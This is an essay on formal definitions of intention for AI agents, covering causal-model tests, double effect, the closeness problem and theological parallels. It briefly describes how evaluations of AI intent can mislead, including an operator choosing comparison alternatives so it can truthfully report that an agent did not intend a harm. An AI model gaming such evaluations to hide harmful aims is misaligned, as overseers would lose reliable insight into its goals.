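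The new definition keeps the sound part of the old one. Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends to affect a variable in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, it intentionally causes that variable's value in at least one setting. They also prove that, in the agent's own model of the world, its decision is an actual cause of every outcome it intentionally causes, so it cannot intentionally cause something it believes it can't affect.

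Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the agent's own model. In a case that goes back to the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, a man is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In the driver's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intentionally cause his uncle's death by running over the pedestrian, even though he wanted his uncle dead.

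Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, this one covers only what lawyers call direct intent. It excludes side effects that an agent foresees as almost certain but does not want, though some of the legal requirements Hal Ashton set out for defining intent in algorithms would include them.

### Following the arrows

An agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the causal diagram has a path of arrows from its decision to the outcome and on to its utility. Ward and colleagues prove this *path criterion* by considering what happens when either part of the path is missing. If no path leads from the decision to the outcome, the outcome has the same value whatever the agent does, so fixing it changes nothing. If no path leads from the outcome to the agent's utility, fixing the outcome changes nothing the agent values. In both cases, removing the outcome from the fixed set doesn't affect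 the comparison, so the outcome never belongs to a minimal set.

In the original drilling example, we can tell that the drought is incidental without any arithmetic, because no arrow leads from it to the agent's utility. It would be incidental whatever drilling cost and however many other plans the agent had.

Conversely, whenever a diagram contains a chain from the decision through an outcome to utility, one can choose equations and probabilities that make the agent intend that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove this by making each variable along the chain copy the one before it, so that the agent's utility depends entirely on the outcome. This does not mean that an agent intends everything on such a chain. The grieving tactical bomber, for example, does not intend the civilian deaths, even though an arrow runs from them to his utility.

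The same criterion applies to an older idea. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, defined an *instrumental control incentive* in order to capture when an agent can use its decision to influence its utility through a particular variable. Suppose the agent follows its best policy, but the variable *X* takes the value it would have had under some other decision *d*. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, some such change alters its expected utility:

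$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

For the drilling agent, let *X* be the cooling and *d* be doing nothing. If the agent drills and pays for the wells but the plant gets no cooling, its utility falls from 90 to −10, so it has an incentive to control the cooling. If it drills and the town keeps its water, its utility stays at 90, so it has no incentive to control the drought. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has no incentive to control a side effect of this kind, even when every optimal policy produces it.

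An agent that minds a harm can have an incentive to control it without intending it. With the fine of 5, the agent would gain if it could drill without causing the drought, so it has an instrumental control incentive on the drought. But it does not intend the drought, because it would still drill if the drought were guaranteed whatever it did. The fine would then apply to the pipeline as well, lowering the pipeline's value to 75.

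An instrumental control incentive can therefore be an incentive either to produce a harm or to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of intention that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published in 2015 is more refined in this respect, because it includes only the variables that determine what the agent does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner built on that definition. Everitt and colleagues also point out that diagrams alone cannot show how strong an incentive is. A missing path is probably the most useful result for a designer, because it rules out both the incentive and the intention before anyone has estimated utilities.

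### Applying the test to real systems

All these definitions assume that someone knows the causal model and that the agent chooses at least nearly optimally given that model. Without the model, one can't work out what fixing an outcome would change. Unless the agent's choices track its utilities, the calculation doesn't show what the agent would do. Everitt and colleagues think the first requirement is easier to meet for designed systems, since the relevant causal arrows often follow from how people built the agent and its objective.

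Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of the test that doesn't require knowing the agent's utilities. An evaluator fixes an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that this version agrees with the original definition if the agent remains optimal under every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when it strictly gains.

They apply it to agents that play CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. Other researchers had trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was directly in front of this agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course, and by the behavioural test it intended to get the coin.

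In early trials, the language model GPT-4 stopped urging a user with heart-attack symptoms to call for help once the user said an ambulance was coming. The researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get help. But GPT-4 also translated bomb-making instructions, then refused when the user claimed to already know how to make the bomb, so a naive reading of the test implied that it had intended to teach the user.

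Trying to fix one outcome can thus also change other things, such as what a system takes its situation to be or which goals it prioritizes. Low scores on later benchmarks are also hard to interpret. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang et al., 2024) uses multiple-choice questions built on the same principle. In one set, a model counts as intending to help if it picks a helpful answer and then switches to a different helpful answer when the first result is guaranteed. The smallest models scored lowest, which the paper links to their weakness at reasoning and adapting. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of skill more than a lack of helpful intentions.

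Fixing one outcome at a time can also miss an intention. In the bottled-water case, suppose an evaluator dries up the town's taps. The pipeline is now worth 85 and drilling is still worth 95, so the agent keeps drilling. The evaluator might conclude that the drought was incidental, although the full definition implies that the agent intended it. To discover this, the evaluator would have to fix the cost as well.

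In general, one may have to check every combination of outcomes, which Ward and colleagues accept is infeasible in practice. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intends an outcome belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than NP-complete ones. They also show that the task becomes manageable if only a small, fixed number of outcomes can matter at once, which they expect in most applications.

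Watching an agent without intervening is less informative still. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned exactly how well two treatments work in its usual patients. The AI must then choose between them for patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Two internal models fit everything an observer has seen. In one, the first treatment succeeds in 20 per cent of the new patients and the second in 80 per cent. In the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. The observer therefore can't tell which treatment the AI would choose.

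The outcome-fixing test depends on what the agent would do if something in its world were held constant. Bellot and colleagues show that past behaviour sometimes rules out some of the agent's possible choices in such a case, but they also prove that it cannot reveal how harmful an AI believes its decisions to be. Their result is a reason to doubt verdicts about intention that rest only on a record of what a system has done. The definition of intention is unaffected, because the AI's own model still determines what it would choose.

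Some systems may have no internal model to discover. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, without learning how those actions work. It starts from the legal philosopher Antony Duff's account, on which people act with the intention of producing a result if they want it, believe that the act might produce it, and act because of that belief. This account doesn't explicitly require planning, but the paper acknowledges that the word "belief" may be a stretch for an agent with no model of the world. An observer could still run the behavioural test on such an agent, but the result would describe how its habits respond to changes and might not reveal any reasoning about means and ends.

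There is no agreed formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls the question an open problem and develops a quantitative measure. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but applies it to the design of a system, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's architecture. This may be a sensible way to judge developers, but it concerns their reasons rather than the agent's. The people who built the computing plant's agent may have wanted only cooling, and the agent could still drill partly for the bottled-water sales.

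## How the verdict depends on the alternatives and on how outcomes are described

Two people can apply the outcome-fixing test to the same agent, agree about its utilities, and still disagree about what it intends. Applying the test means checking whether some alternative would be at least as good as the chosen action if a result were guaranteed, which requires choosing which alternatives to compare and which variables describe the results. If no choice is better than any other, the distinction between means and side effects depends on how the modeler describes the decision rather than on the agent.

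### Compared with what?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show the effect of the reference set with a man who has two job offers, each paying $1,000. The first job would also impress his girlfriend, and the second would please his parents. He assigns a utility of 5 to the money, 3 to impressing his girlfriend, 2 to pleasing his parents and −1 to working. The first job therefore has a utility of 7, the second 6 and no job 0, so he takes the first.

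Suppose the reference set contains only not working. Not working would be worth 5 if he were sure of the money anyway, and 3 if he were sure of impressing his girlfriend. It would be worth 8, and beat the job, only if he were sure of both, so he intends both. Now suppose the set contains only the second job. If he were sure of impressing his girlfriend anyway, the second job would be worth 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9, and he would take it. He therefore intends only to impress her.

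Putting every alternative in the set doesn't solve the problem. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a philanthropist called Daniel values each school or clinic he supports at 1 and subtracts 1 for overhead. He chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, for a total of 8, over one that supports two schools and five clinics, for a total of 6. If he could have the five schools anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and he would choose it instead. Because guaranteeing the schools changes his choice, the definition implies that he intends to support schools but not clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this wrong, and avoid it by comparing his choice only with doing nothing.

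Comparing an action only with doing nothing can miss some of the agent's intentions. For example, a man can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, save only George, or save nobody. He saves George. Relative to doing nothing, he counts as intending to save George but not as intending to spare his shoes, because doing nothing would also spare them. To capture the second intention, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the option that society regards as moral to the reference set. This gives the intuitive answer, but it makes the test depend on a moral judgement, when the test was supposed to provide independent evidence for such judgements.

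The reference set can also determine whether an agent intends a harm. In the bottled-water version of the drilling case, where the drought earns the plant an extra 5, the two alternatives lead to different verdicts.

| Alternative to drilling | Results the agent intends |
|---|---|
| Build pipeline | Lower cost and the drought, together |
| Do nothing | Cooling |

Guaranteeing the cooling is enough to make doing nothing the better plan, so the drought does not count as intended. An operator who compared drilling only with doing nothing could truthfully report that the agent did not intend the drought.

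The choice of alternatives matters only for harms that the agent stands to gain from. If guaranteeing a harm never makes any alternative more attractive to the agent, whatever else is guaranteed with it, the harm can't belong to a minimal set under any reference set. The drought is therefore incidental in both the original case and the case of the fine, whichever alternatives the modeller picks.

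### Intending one thing rather than another

Peet argues in *Contrastive Intentions* for contrastivism, the view that intention relates an agent, an action and an alternative, much as a preference relates two options. Suppose that Ben, for money, keeps pumping gas into a house with a family inside. He intends to kill the family *rather than stop pumping*, but he doesn't intend to kill them *rather than let them live*, because he would not try to stop them if they left. Peet thinks that people who say without qualification that someone intends to kill usually mean "rather than not kill", and in that sense Ben doesn't intend to kill.

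One of Michael Bratman's examples gives contrastivism some independent support. Michael plays two video games at once, knowing that he can't hit the target in both. If he hits the first target, he does so intentionally. But if he simply intended to hit each target, his intentions would be inconsistent. Peet replies that Michael intends to hit the first rather than neither, and the second rather than neither, and that these two intentions are consistent.

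Peet uses alternatives to describe which package Ben chose over which other package, whereas the formal test uses them to identify what made the chosen package better. If the family were going to die anyway, Ben would still keep pumping, since stopping would cost him his $3 million. The test therefore implies that he does not intend the deaths, even when the only alternative is to stop.

Comparing killing with not killing, with everything else as similar as possible, is more useful for separating means from side effects. A maximizer's utility function already contains this comparison as the harm's contribution to the total, so the modeller does not have to choose an alternative plan.

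Questions such as "What did you do it for?" often contain a hidden comparison, and for a maximizer the comparison is unavoidable. Adding 50 to every utility would not change any of its choices, so an outcome's utility is meaningful only relative to the utilities of other outcomes. Daniel's case also becomes less puzzling if we compare his programme with each alternative separately. The schools and the clinics were both his reasons for choosing it over doing nothing, but only the schools were his reason for choosing it over the second programme, which had more clinics.

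Contrastivism therefore seems to be the right form for the concept, at least for this kind of agent, but picking one comparison and presenting it as the whole answer is arbitrary. A safer rule is to compare the chosen plan with each plan the agent actually scored, and to count a harm as sought if it appears in the result of any comparison. This rule is strict about small bonuses, but an operator can't evade it by leaving out the pipeline. Maximizers also still differ from people under this rule. Peet says that intentions resemble preferences only in structure, because an intention commits the agent to something, and a bare maximizer ranks options without that commitment.

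### People who only need to seem dead

The choice of variables raises an older difficulty, the closeness problem, which is how to decide when a harm is so bound up with an intended means that it counts as intended too. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) quotes Philippa Foot's example of explorers who have a stick of dynamite and are trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect.

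Bennett, in *Morality and Consequences*, argues that the same reasoning applies to the terror bomber. The bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be inoperative only for long enough that people believe they are dead and the war ends sooner. If the civilians came back to life afterwards, his plan would still have succeeded. He knows they won't, but on a strict reading he intends only that their bodies be inoperative for that long.

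This argument is hard to block by refusing to divide permanent changes into stages. Bennett describes a politician who breaks up a trade union so that it can't call a strike in December. The politician knows that the union will never recover, but he would have acted the same way if it were going to recover in January. He seems to intend the one-month collapse and merely foresee the rest. Bennett also rejects the reply that death is "too close" to the intended damage, because nobody has explained what closeness is or why it should matter morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear resolution of the problem has emerged.

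Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, answers that something has to produce the appearance of death, and the bomber chose killing when he could have tried holograms, so killing is his means. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that this kind of answer would also imply that someone who stops a murderous attacker with a flame-thrower must intend to kill him as a means of incapacitating him. Yet McMahan finds it plausible that the defender need not intend the death.

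Delaney also discusses a case by Mark Johnston that his own answer does not cover. Enemy leaders in an impregnable fortress have screens that show only whether nuclear weapons have exploded over civilian targets. The explosions persuade them to surrender, and the deaths contribute nothing to the surrender. Delaney responds by treating some effects as so tightly linked that a rational agent can't intend one without the other, though he admits that this link is vague.

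In a causal model, Bennett and Delaney disagree about which arrows to draw. If the deaths cause the appearance of death, which causes the surrender, the bomber intends the deaths. Bennett can instead draw one arrow from the damaged bodies to the appearance and another to the deaths. As before, the surrender is worth 100 to the bomber and the deaths are worth −3. Guaranteeing only the appearance would make staying on the ground worth 100, more than the 97 he gets from flying. Guaranteeing only the deaths would make staying worth −3, so in this model he intends the appearance but not the deaths.

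### The looping trolley

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner obtain the same pair of answers for a variant of the trolley problem in which the side track loops back to the main track. The trolley will stop before it reaches the five people only if it hits the man on the loop. Their model has separate variables for whether the trolley hits him, whether he dies, and whether the trolley stops. The first causes the other two.

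Suppose the bystander's utility falls by 1 for each death. Pulling the lever is worth −1 and leaving it alone is worth −5. If the trolley were going to hit the man anyway, he would die and the five would live, so leaving the lever alone would also be worth −1. If his death were guaranteed but the collision were not, the trolley would still kill the five, and leaving the lever alone would be worth −6. Only guaranteeing the collision makes leaving the lever alone as good as pulling it, so the bystander intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

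If the model has a single variable for hitting the man and killing him, guaranteeing his death also stops the trolley, so the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this model suits someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. They conclude that intention depends on the choice of variables.

A finer description can also add intentions that a cruder one misses. Suppose a student values good grades at 10, the job they will bring her at 10, and studying at −1. Guaranteeing the grades also guarantees the job, so the grades alone form a minimal set, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job, which is absurd. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from her grades and assigning the value of 10 to that instead of to the grades themselves. She then intends both the grades and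 the job.

### Quinn's repair

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, accepts a strict reading of intention and bases the moral distinction on how the agent involves the victims. In *direct agency*, an agent harms people by deliberately involving them in something so that their involvement will further its purpose. In *indirect agency*, the agent intends no such involvement, or the involvement doesn't contribute to the harm. Quinn holds that direct agency needs a stronger justification because it treats the victims as though they were available for the agent's purposes.

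On this view, it doesn't matter whether the terror bomber intends the deaths, because he intends his bombs to explode on the civilians, and the explosions kill them. The verdict on the looping trolley is the same whether the model has one variable or two, because the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man. The drilling agent's original plan does not use the townspeople, so it involves only indirect agency.

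Fischer and colleagues argue that the closeness problem arises again under this definition. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out without Sam listening, so he sends Sam to a coffeehouse with a false story about music. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing nearby and foresees that one will kill Sam, and one does. Because Jack deliberately involves Sam in a way that leads to his death, this is direct agency. Yet Sam's death does not further Jack's aim, much as the civilian deaths do not further the tactical bomber's.

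Quinn could reply that the harm has to come from precisely the aspect of the involvement that was useful, but a requirement strict enough to exclude Jack also excludes the terror bomber. Jack needed Sam to be out of the library, which isn't what killed Sam, and the bomber needed the civilians to seem dead, which isn't what killed them.

Fischer and colleagues also doubt that Quinn's distinction has the moral importance he gives it. Suppose a bomb threatens some valuable books in a library. In one version, the agents ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry it away, and it kills her. In another, they move the bomb to the table where she is working, and it kills her. The agents use Mary only in the first version, but killing her seems equally hard to justify in both. This objection is strong against Quinn's moral claim, but it does not remove the difference between the two plans.

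McMahan keeps the general idea but defines direct agency by what the agent intends and believes. The agent must strictly intend some effect on a person, and that effect must meet one of three conditions:

- it is itself bad for the person;
- the agent believes that it is bad for the person under another description;
- the agent believes that, in the circumstances, it is enough to cause the person significant harm or a high probability of such harm.

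One of his examples shows why beliefs and intentions matter. Someone asks their wealthy uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, and lightning kills him. If they only wanted the windows closed, the one-in-a-million risk was a side effect. If they wanted the inheritance and hoped for lightning, exposing him to that risk was the purpose of the request. The causal chain is the same in both cases, and Quinn's definition does not distinguish them, but McMahan's does, because in the second case the speaker strictly intends to expose the uncle to the risk.

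McMahan adds that some facts cancel the usual objection to direct agency. For example, calling someone for jury duty restricts their liberty, but they have a duty to serve. His definition still seems to class Jack's plan as direct agency, since Jack intends Sam to make a drive that Jack believes will kill him. Under this definition, the harm need not be useful to the agent, as long as the agent knowingly causes it through something it intends to do to the victim.

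### Who chooses the variables?

In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework, a world is complete when every variable in the model has a value. Someone therefore has to choose the variables before defining a utility function over complete worlds.

It is natural to describe outcomes as the agent's own model does, and Ward and colleagues call this the standard interpretation when assessing intent. Bennett reports a related suggestion by Gilbert Harman that if an agent thinks of two results only as a lump, we shouldn't say that it intends one and not the other. Bennett replies that an arsonist can separate the building's destruction from the insurance payment just by imagining the building restoring itself after the company has paid. A maximizer with a very detailed model would lump few results together. It would therefore strictly intend fewer harms than an agent with a cruder model that did the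 same things, which makes strict intention a poor measure of how objectionable its plan is.

Facts about cause and effect rule out some models. If the looping trolley would stop even when the man survived being hit, a model that merges the hit with the death is wrong about what would happen if he wore armour. Similarly, a model that used one variable for "groundwater pumped out" and "taps dry" would make the drought a means to cooling the plant, and would wrongly predict that trucking water into the town would overheat the plant. The choice between a merged and a divided model is therefore partly factual. However, the facts don't determine where to stop dividing, and Bennett's argument relies on this.

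An observer still has to say which results are harms and which are done to people. Delaney warns against "backsolving", or deciding that an act is wrong and then sorting its effects into intended and foreseen to fit. The observer can avoid this by naming the harms before examining how the agent chose, and then using the agent's model to work out what it was aiming for and what it expected to follow. The observer's moral views then affect which results to examine, but not whether the agent's plan depended on those results.

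## Whether better foresight turns side effects into means

So far the drilling agent has used a simple causal model, in which the drought leads to at most one thing the agent values. A more capable agent would predict the results of its plans better. It could become more certain that a harm will occur, but this would not turn the harm from a side effect into a means. It could also learn more about what the harm will lead to, which sometimes does make the harm a means, because the agent may discover a use for it.

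### Does certainty make a harm intended?

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham distinguished direct from oblique intention. A person directly intends a consequence if the prospect of producing it was one of the causes that led them to act. They obliquely intend it if they thought it likely but the prospect of producing it was not one of those causes.

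Bentham's example is the death of King William II of England, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot during a stag hunt. Suppose Tyrrel aimed at the stag and had no wish to kill the king, but saw that he was as likely to kill one as the other. Bentham would say that Tyrrel killed the king with oblique intention. If Tyrrel shot the king to rob his body, the intention was direct. Criminal lawyers now usually reserve "oblique intention" for results that a person foresees as practically certain, but for Bentham the result only had to appear likely. His two kinds of intention differ in whether the prospect of the death moved Tyrrel to shoot, not in how likely the death appeared.

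Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, went further and proposed that a person intends every consequence they foresee as "certain or probable". He reasoned that people can't escape responsibility for a harm they foresaw by saying they didn't desire it. This is a good reason to hold people responsible for their side effects, but it doesn't show that side effects and means play the same role in a plan. Sidgwick kept the word "motive" for the consequences a person desires, so on his view someone who commits perjury to save a parent's life has a wrong intention and a good motive. In his terms, the drilling agent intends the drought but has no motive for it, so he still distinguishes means from side effects, using motive instead of intention.

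Roderick Chisholm defended a weaker principle, discussed in Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. It holds that if a rational person acts with the intention of bringing about *p*, and believes that by doing so he will bring about both *p* and *q*, then he acts with the intention of bringing about *p and q*. A hunter who shoots a stag, knowing that the shot will also kill the king, therefore intends the two deaths together, but Chisholm denied that he intends the king's death on its own. Boyle and Sullivan (1977) point out in *The diffusiveness of intention principle* that Sidgwick's view has no such restriction and implies that the hunter simply intends the king's death.

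Boyle and Sullivan reject even Chisholm's version, because an agent may struggle against an effect that it foresees. For example, a person with a stutter may intend to speak, knowing that she will stutter, without intending to speak and stutter (an example Mooney takes from Mark Murphy in *Divine Intentions and the Problem of Evil*).

Duff thinks that Chisholm was partly right but chose the wrong conjunction. He discusses Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to help his friends escape and killed twelve people living nearby. Duff argues that even if Barrett was certain that people would die, he intended to explode the bomb *despite* the fact that it would cause death. Saying that he intended to explode it *and* cause death would wrongly suggest that he acted partly in order to kill. Duff still holds Barrett fully responsible and says that he killed his victims intentionally,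 but denies that he acted with the intention of killing them.

Unlike "and", "despite" indicates whether the second result counted for or against the action. A maximizer's utility function also contains this information, and an effect can count for or against an action at any level of probability. Hart and Hill (2022), in *Does God Intend that Sin Occur?*, observe that people can foresee that walking will wear down their soles, and fighter pilots can foresee a sonic boom, without intending either. Duff imagines a man so desperate to leave London that he boards the first available plane, which he knows is going to Manchester. If it landed in Luton, his action would not have failed, so he doesn't intend to go to Manchester.

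Conversely, an agent can intend a result that it thinks unlikely. Duff describes someone who fires at a distant target, intending to hit it but expecting to miss. The shooter only has to believe that there is some chance of success and to have some control over the result. A dice player, who lacks that control, can hope for a double six but can't intend to throw one. Duff also describes a surgeon whose operation is a patient's only chance of survival but will probably kill him. The surgeon is trying to prevent the patient's death, even though it is the likely result.

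For a maximizer, a short calculation makes the same point. Let *q* be the probability that drilling dries up the town, and let *v* be what a drought would add to the agent's utility, including everything the drought leads to. Its contribution to the expected utility of drilling is then

$$q \times v$$

Greater certainty raises *q* towards 1 but can't change the sign of *v*. In the original case *v* is 0, so the drought contributes nothing however certain it is. If the government fines the plant 5 for a drought, an even chance of one contributes −2.5 and certainty contributes −5, so becoming certain gives the agent a stronger reason not to drill. If a drought would instead bring 5 in bottled-water sales, even a 1 per cent chance of one contributes +0.05, which is a weak reason to drill.

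### Finding uses for a harm

A better model of the world can change *v* as well as *q*. Suppose the drilling agent learns in detail what will happen after the town's taps run dry.

| Effect of the drought | Change in the agent's utility |
|---|---|
| The plant sells more bottled water | +5 |
| Residents leave, so electricity becomes cheaper | +1 |
| Dust clogs the plant's air filters | −2 |
| Residents sue the plant | −7 |
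| Total | −3 |

The causal diagram now has four paths from the drought to the agent's utility. In the original case there were none, so Ward and colleagues' path criterion was enough to show that the drought was incidental. The criterion can't show that here, and in a sufficiently detailed model it would show almost no event to be incidental, because nearly every event at least slightly affects a price, a machine or a person that the agent's utility depends on.

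An effect can have a path to utility without being intended, so a well-informed agent need not intend nearly everything it causes. Whether it intends the drought also depends on the size and direction of the drought's contribution, and on whether the drought belongs to a minimal set in the outcome-fixing test.

With all four effects, drilling is worth 90 − 3 = 87. Guaranteeing the low cost of 10 makes the pipeline worth 90, which already beats drilling. Guaranteeing the drought as well would make the pipeline worse, so the agent does not intend the drought, even though it benefits from the drought in two ways.

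Now suppose nobody sues. The drought's total contribution is +4 and drilling is worth 94. As in the simpler bottled-water case, the pipeline matches drilling only when we guarantee both the low cost and the drought, so the agent intends the drought. The agent foresaw everything in both cases, and the verdict changed because the residents responded differently to the harm.

With a detailed model, the outcome-fixing test can also classify a harm differently from its benefits. Suppose the extra sales are worth 8 and the lawsuits cost 10, so that the drought's total contribution is again −3 and drilling is worth 87. Guaranteeing the sales alone would make the pipeline worth 88. The test therefore implies that the agent intends the extra sales but not the drought that produces them. This makes some sense, because the agent would prefer to have the customers without the drought, and it would pay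 to prevent the drought even if that meant losing the customers.

An agent has no general reason to expect that learning more will make a given harm look useful. If its beliefs are well calibrated, its present estimate of *v* already equals the probability-weighted average of the estimates it might reach by learning more. An agent that now puts *v* at 0 should therefore expect any chance of discovering a benefit to be balanced by a chance of discovering a drawback. It can, however, expect few harms to stay at exactly 0. Better foresight turns some harms that the agent was indifferent to into means, and others into drawbacks that it accepts. This argument applies only to a fixed plan, since an agent that learns before it chooses will favour plans whose effects turn out to help it.

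### Two agents with the same plan

Suppose two drilling agents differ only in what they know. The informed agent knows that the drought will bring 5 in extra sales, and the uninformed agent thinks it will bring nothing. Drilling is worth 95 to the informed agent and 90 to the uninformed one. Both value the pipeline at 80, so both drill.

To see when the knowledge would change the choice, let *G* be the amount by which drilling leads the best alternative without the benefit from the harm, and let *b* be that benefit. Knowing about the benefit changes the choice only if

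$$-b < G < 0$$

Drilling must be the worse option without the benefit, but by less than the benefit is worth. Here *G* is 10, so the knowledge makes no difference. If the wells cost 23 instead of 10, *G* would be −3. The uninformed agent would then value drilling at only 77 and build the pipeline, while the informed agent would value drilling at 82 and drill. In that case the sales would clearly explain why the town has no water.

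The original prices are harder to interpret, because the informed agent would have drilled even without the sales. Duff holds that people act in order to bring about a result only if they would not have acted in the same way without wanting it and believing that their action might produce it. He considers someone who returns a lost wallet to get a reward, but who would have returned it anyway because that is the right thing to do. He concludes that this person's full aim is to get the reward *or* return the property. The cheaper wells alone would make the informed agent drill. So would the extra sales, since drilling would be worth 85 even if the wells cost as much as the pipeline. By Duff's reasoning, the agent drills in order to save money or sell more water.

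But Duff also thinks that people can welcome a result without acting to bring it about. A teacher fails Pat's essay, knowing that this will hurt her and wanting it to. The teacher may still be failing it only because it deserves to fail. Duff suggests testing this by asking whether the teacher would think the action had failed if Pat were not hurt.

The test of failure doesn't work well for a maximizer. If the drought brought no extra customers, the informed agent would get 90 instead of 95, which is worse than it expected, but no particular total separates success from failure. A bare maximizer also lacks anything like the teacher's commitment to fair marking that could lead it to set a benefit aside.

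Sidgwick doubted that even people can set a benefit aside. He argued that a person who wants a result, and believes an action will promote it, can't take the action without acting from that desire. He allowed one exception, where the details of the action can vary. In an example he takes from Bentham, a man prosecutes, out of malice, someone he believes is guilty. If prosecuting is his duty, he should go ahead, but he can refuse to take unfair advantage of his enemy or insult him needlessly.

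The two drilling agents also differ in the details of their choices. Given two sites where wells cost the same, one of which would dry up the whole town and the other only half, the informed agent picks the first and the uninformed agent has no preference. If the government sends water trucks, the informed agent would pay up to 5 to keep them away, and the uninformed agent would pay nothing. The two agents chose the same plan only because they had few options. An observer who wants to know whether an agent has found a use for a harm should therefore look at how it carries out the plan and how it responds to efforts to relieve the harm.

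### Strong and weak means

Shelly Kagan's distinction between strong and weak means helps explain why we learn so little from causal paths. A strong means is something the goal requires, while a weak means only affects how the goal comes about. The civilian deaths are a strong means for the terror bomber because there would be no surrender without them.

For an example of a weak means, suppose that the drought empties the town's streets, so a lorry bringing a pump to the computing plant drives through the town instead of around it. The drought is then part of the causal history of the cooling. But the pump would have arrived on time by either route, so without the drought the plant would have been just as cool and the agent's utility would have been the same. It would therefore be misleading to say that the agent drilled for the sake of the drought.

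Whether something is a strong means depends on how we describe the goal. The extra bottled-water sales are irrelevant if the agent's goal is to cool the plant, but if its goal is a total of 95, it can't reach that total without the drought. A person can have the more modest goal, but a maximizer counts every improvement to its total. If the shorter road saves even 0.01 in fuel, the lorry's route is no longer neutral, because the agent needs the drought to achieve its exact total. Merely weak means therefore become rarer as an agent's model becomes more detailed. Most of the contributions that replace them may be tiny, and they affect the agent's choice only if another plan is almost as good.

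Mooney argues that people regularly rely on causal steps they don't intend, even when they know about those steps. Raising a hand depends on a chain of events in the nerves and muscles. Someone who knows the physiology can think about it while raising a hand, yet apparently intends only to raise it. If scientists turned out to be wrong about how muscles work, the action would still have succeeded.

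The outcome-fixing test implies the opposite, at least if the agent's model includes the nerve signals. If the right signals were going to occur anyway, the hand would rise without any decision to raise it, so the signals form a minimal set. Mooney's verdict is more convincing for people, who don't choose between patterns of nerve signals, than for an agent that compares plans at that level of detail and selects one for the signals it would produce.

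### An agent that knows everything

Philosophers of religion have examined the extreme case of an agent that foresees every consequence of its actions. If foreseeing an outcome with certainty were enough for intending it, an all-knowing God who created the world would intend every evil in it. Hart and Hill conclude that God intends that people sin, but they base this on passages of the Bible and deny that it follows even from certain foresight.

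Knowing the *uses* of an evil raises a different problem. In *Does God choose the reasons he acts on?*, Alexander Pruss (2011) imagines that Sam has cancer and Sally prays for him. God has two reasons to cure Sam: cancer is bad, and Sally asked. Pruss finds it implausible that God must also choose which reason to act on, since God would then need reasons for that choice, and usually there are none. He concludes that God typically acts for all the reasons that favour an action, and calls this "divine omnirationality".

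In a later post, Pruss (2011) applies the idea to harm. If God has a reason to punish a sinner, and something bad but not disproportionate happens to her, then it happens at least partly as a punishment. Pruss allows that something, such as forgiveness, may cancel the reason. Like Pruss's God, a bare maximizer has no further choice to make about its reasons, but nothing cancels a benefit that its utility function includes. If it knows every use of a harm, then every welcome effect of that harm plays a part in its reasons.

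For unwelcome effects, however, Pruss suggests that an ideal deliberator would consider the reasons against an action and harm someone *despite* them when the case for acting was strong enough. An agent can know everything and still accept such effects.

Mooney tries to show that God can choose a world *because* of its goods without intending its evils, even when certain evils are needed to produce those goods. He compares this to choosing between several possible lives. All of them contain some suffering, and the best includes a serious car accident. Someone who picks that life intends to live it, but Mooney's intuition is that they merely tolerate the accident. Like Chisholm, he thinks it may be possible to intend a whole without intending each part. He also suggests that God could select a world under a short description that mentions no evils, such as "the best possible world".

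An expected-utility maximizer selects its plan in much the same way, as the best one available, so Mooney's proposal would apply to it too. But the car accident is an ordinary side effect. It does no good in the life he describes, and the person would choose the same life if every life on offer included the accident. The evils Mooney wants to explain are different, because the goods depend on them. In one of his examples, people need hardship to develop certain virtues, so a world without it would lack those virtues and might no longer be the best. The phrase "the best possible world" doesn't mention the hardship, but the hardship is still part of what makes that world best. Mooney therefore has to rely on the comparison with raising a hand.

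Power changes the problem differently than knowledge does. According to Hart and Hill, Augustine argued that an all-powerful God finds it no harder to prevent something unwanted than to produce something wanted. They take this to suggest that God does, in a way, wish evil to exist. Aquinas took a middle position, that God wills neither that evil occur nor that it not occur, but only to allow it. Tollefsen (2013), in *Does God Intend Death?*, follows Aquinas in arguing that God never intends a human being's death, because God wills only what is good and human life is always a good. This argument rests on a premise about what God values, which does not follow from knowledge or power.

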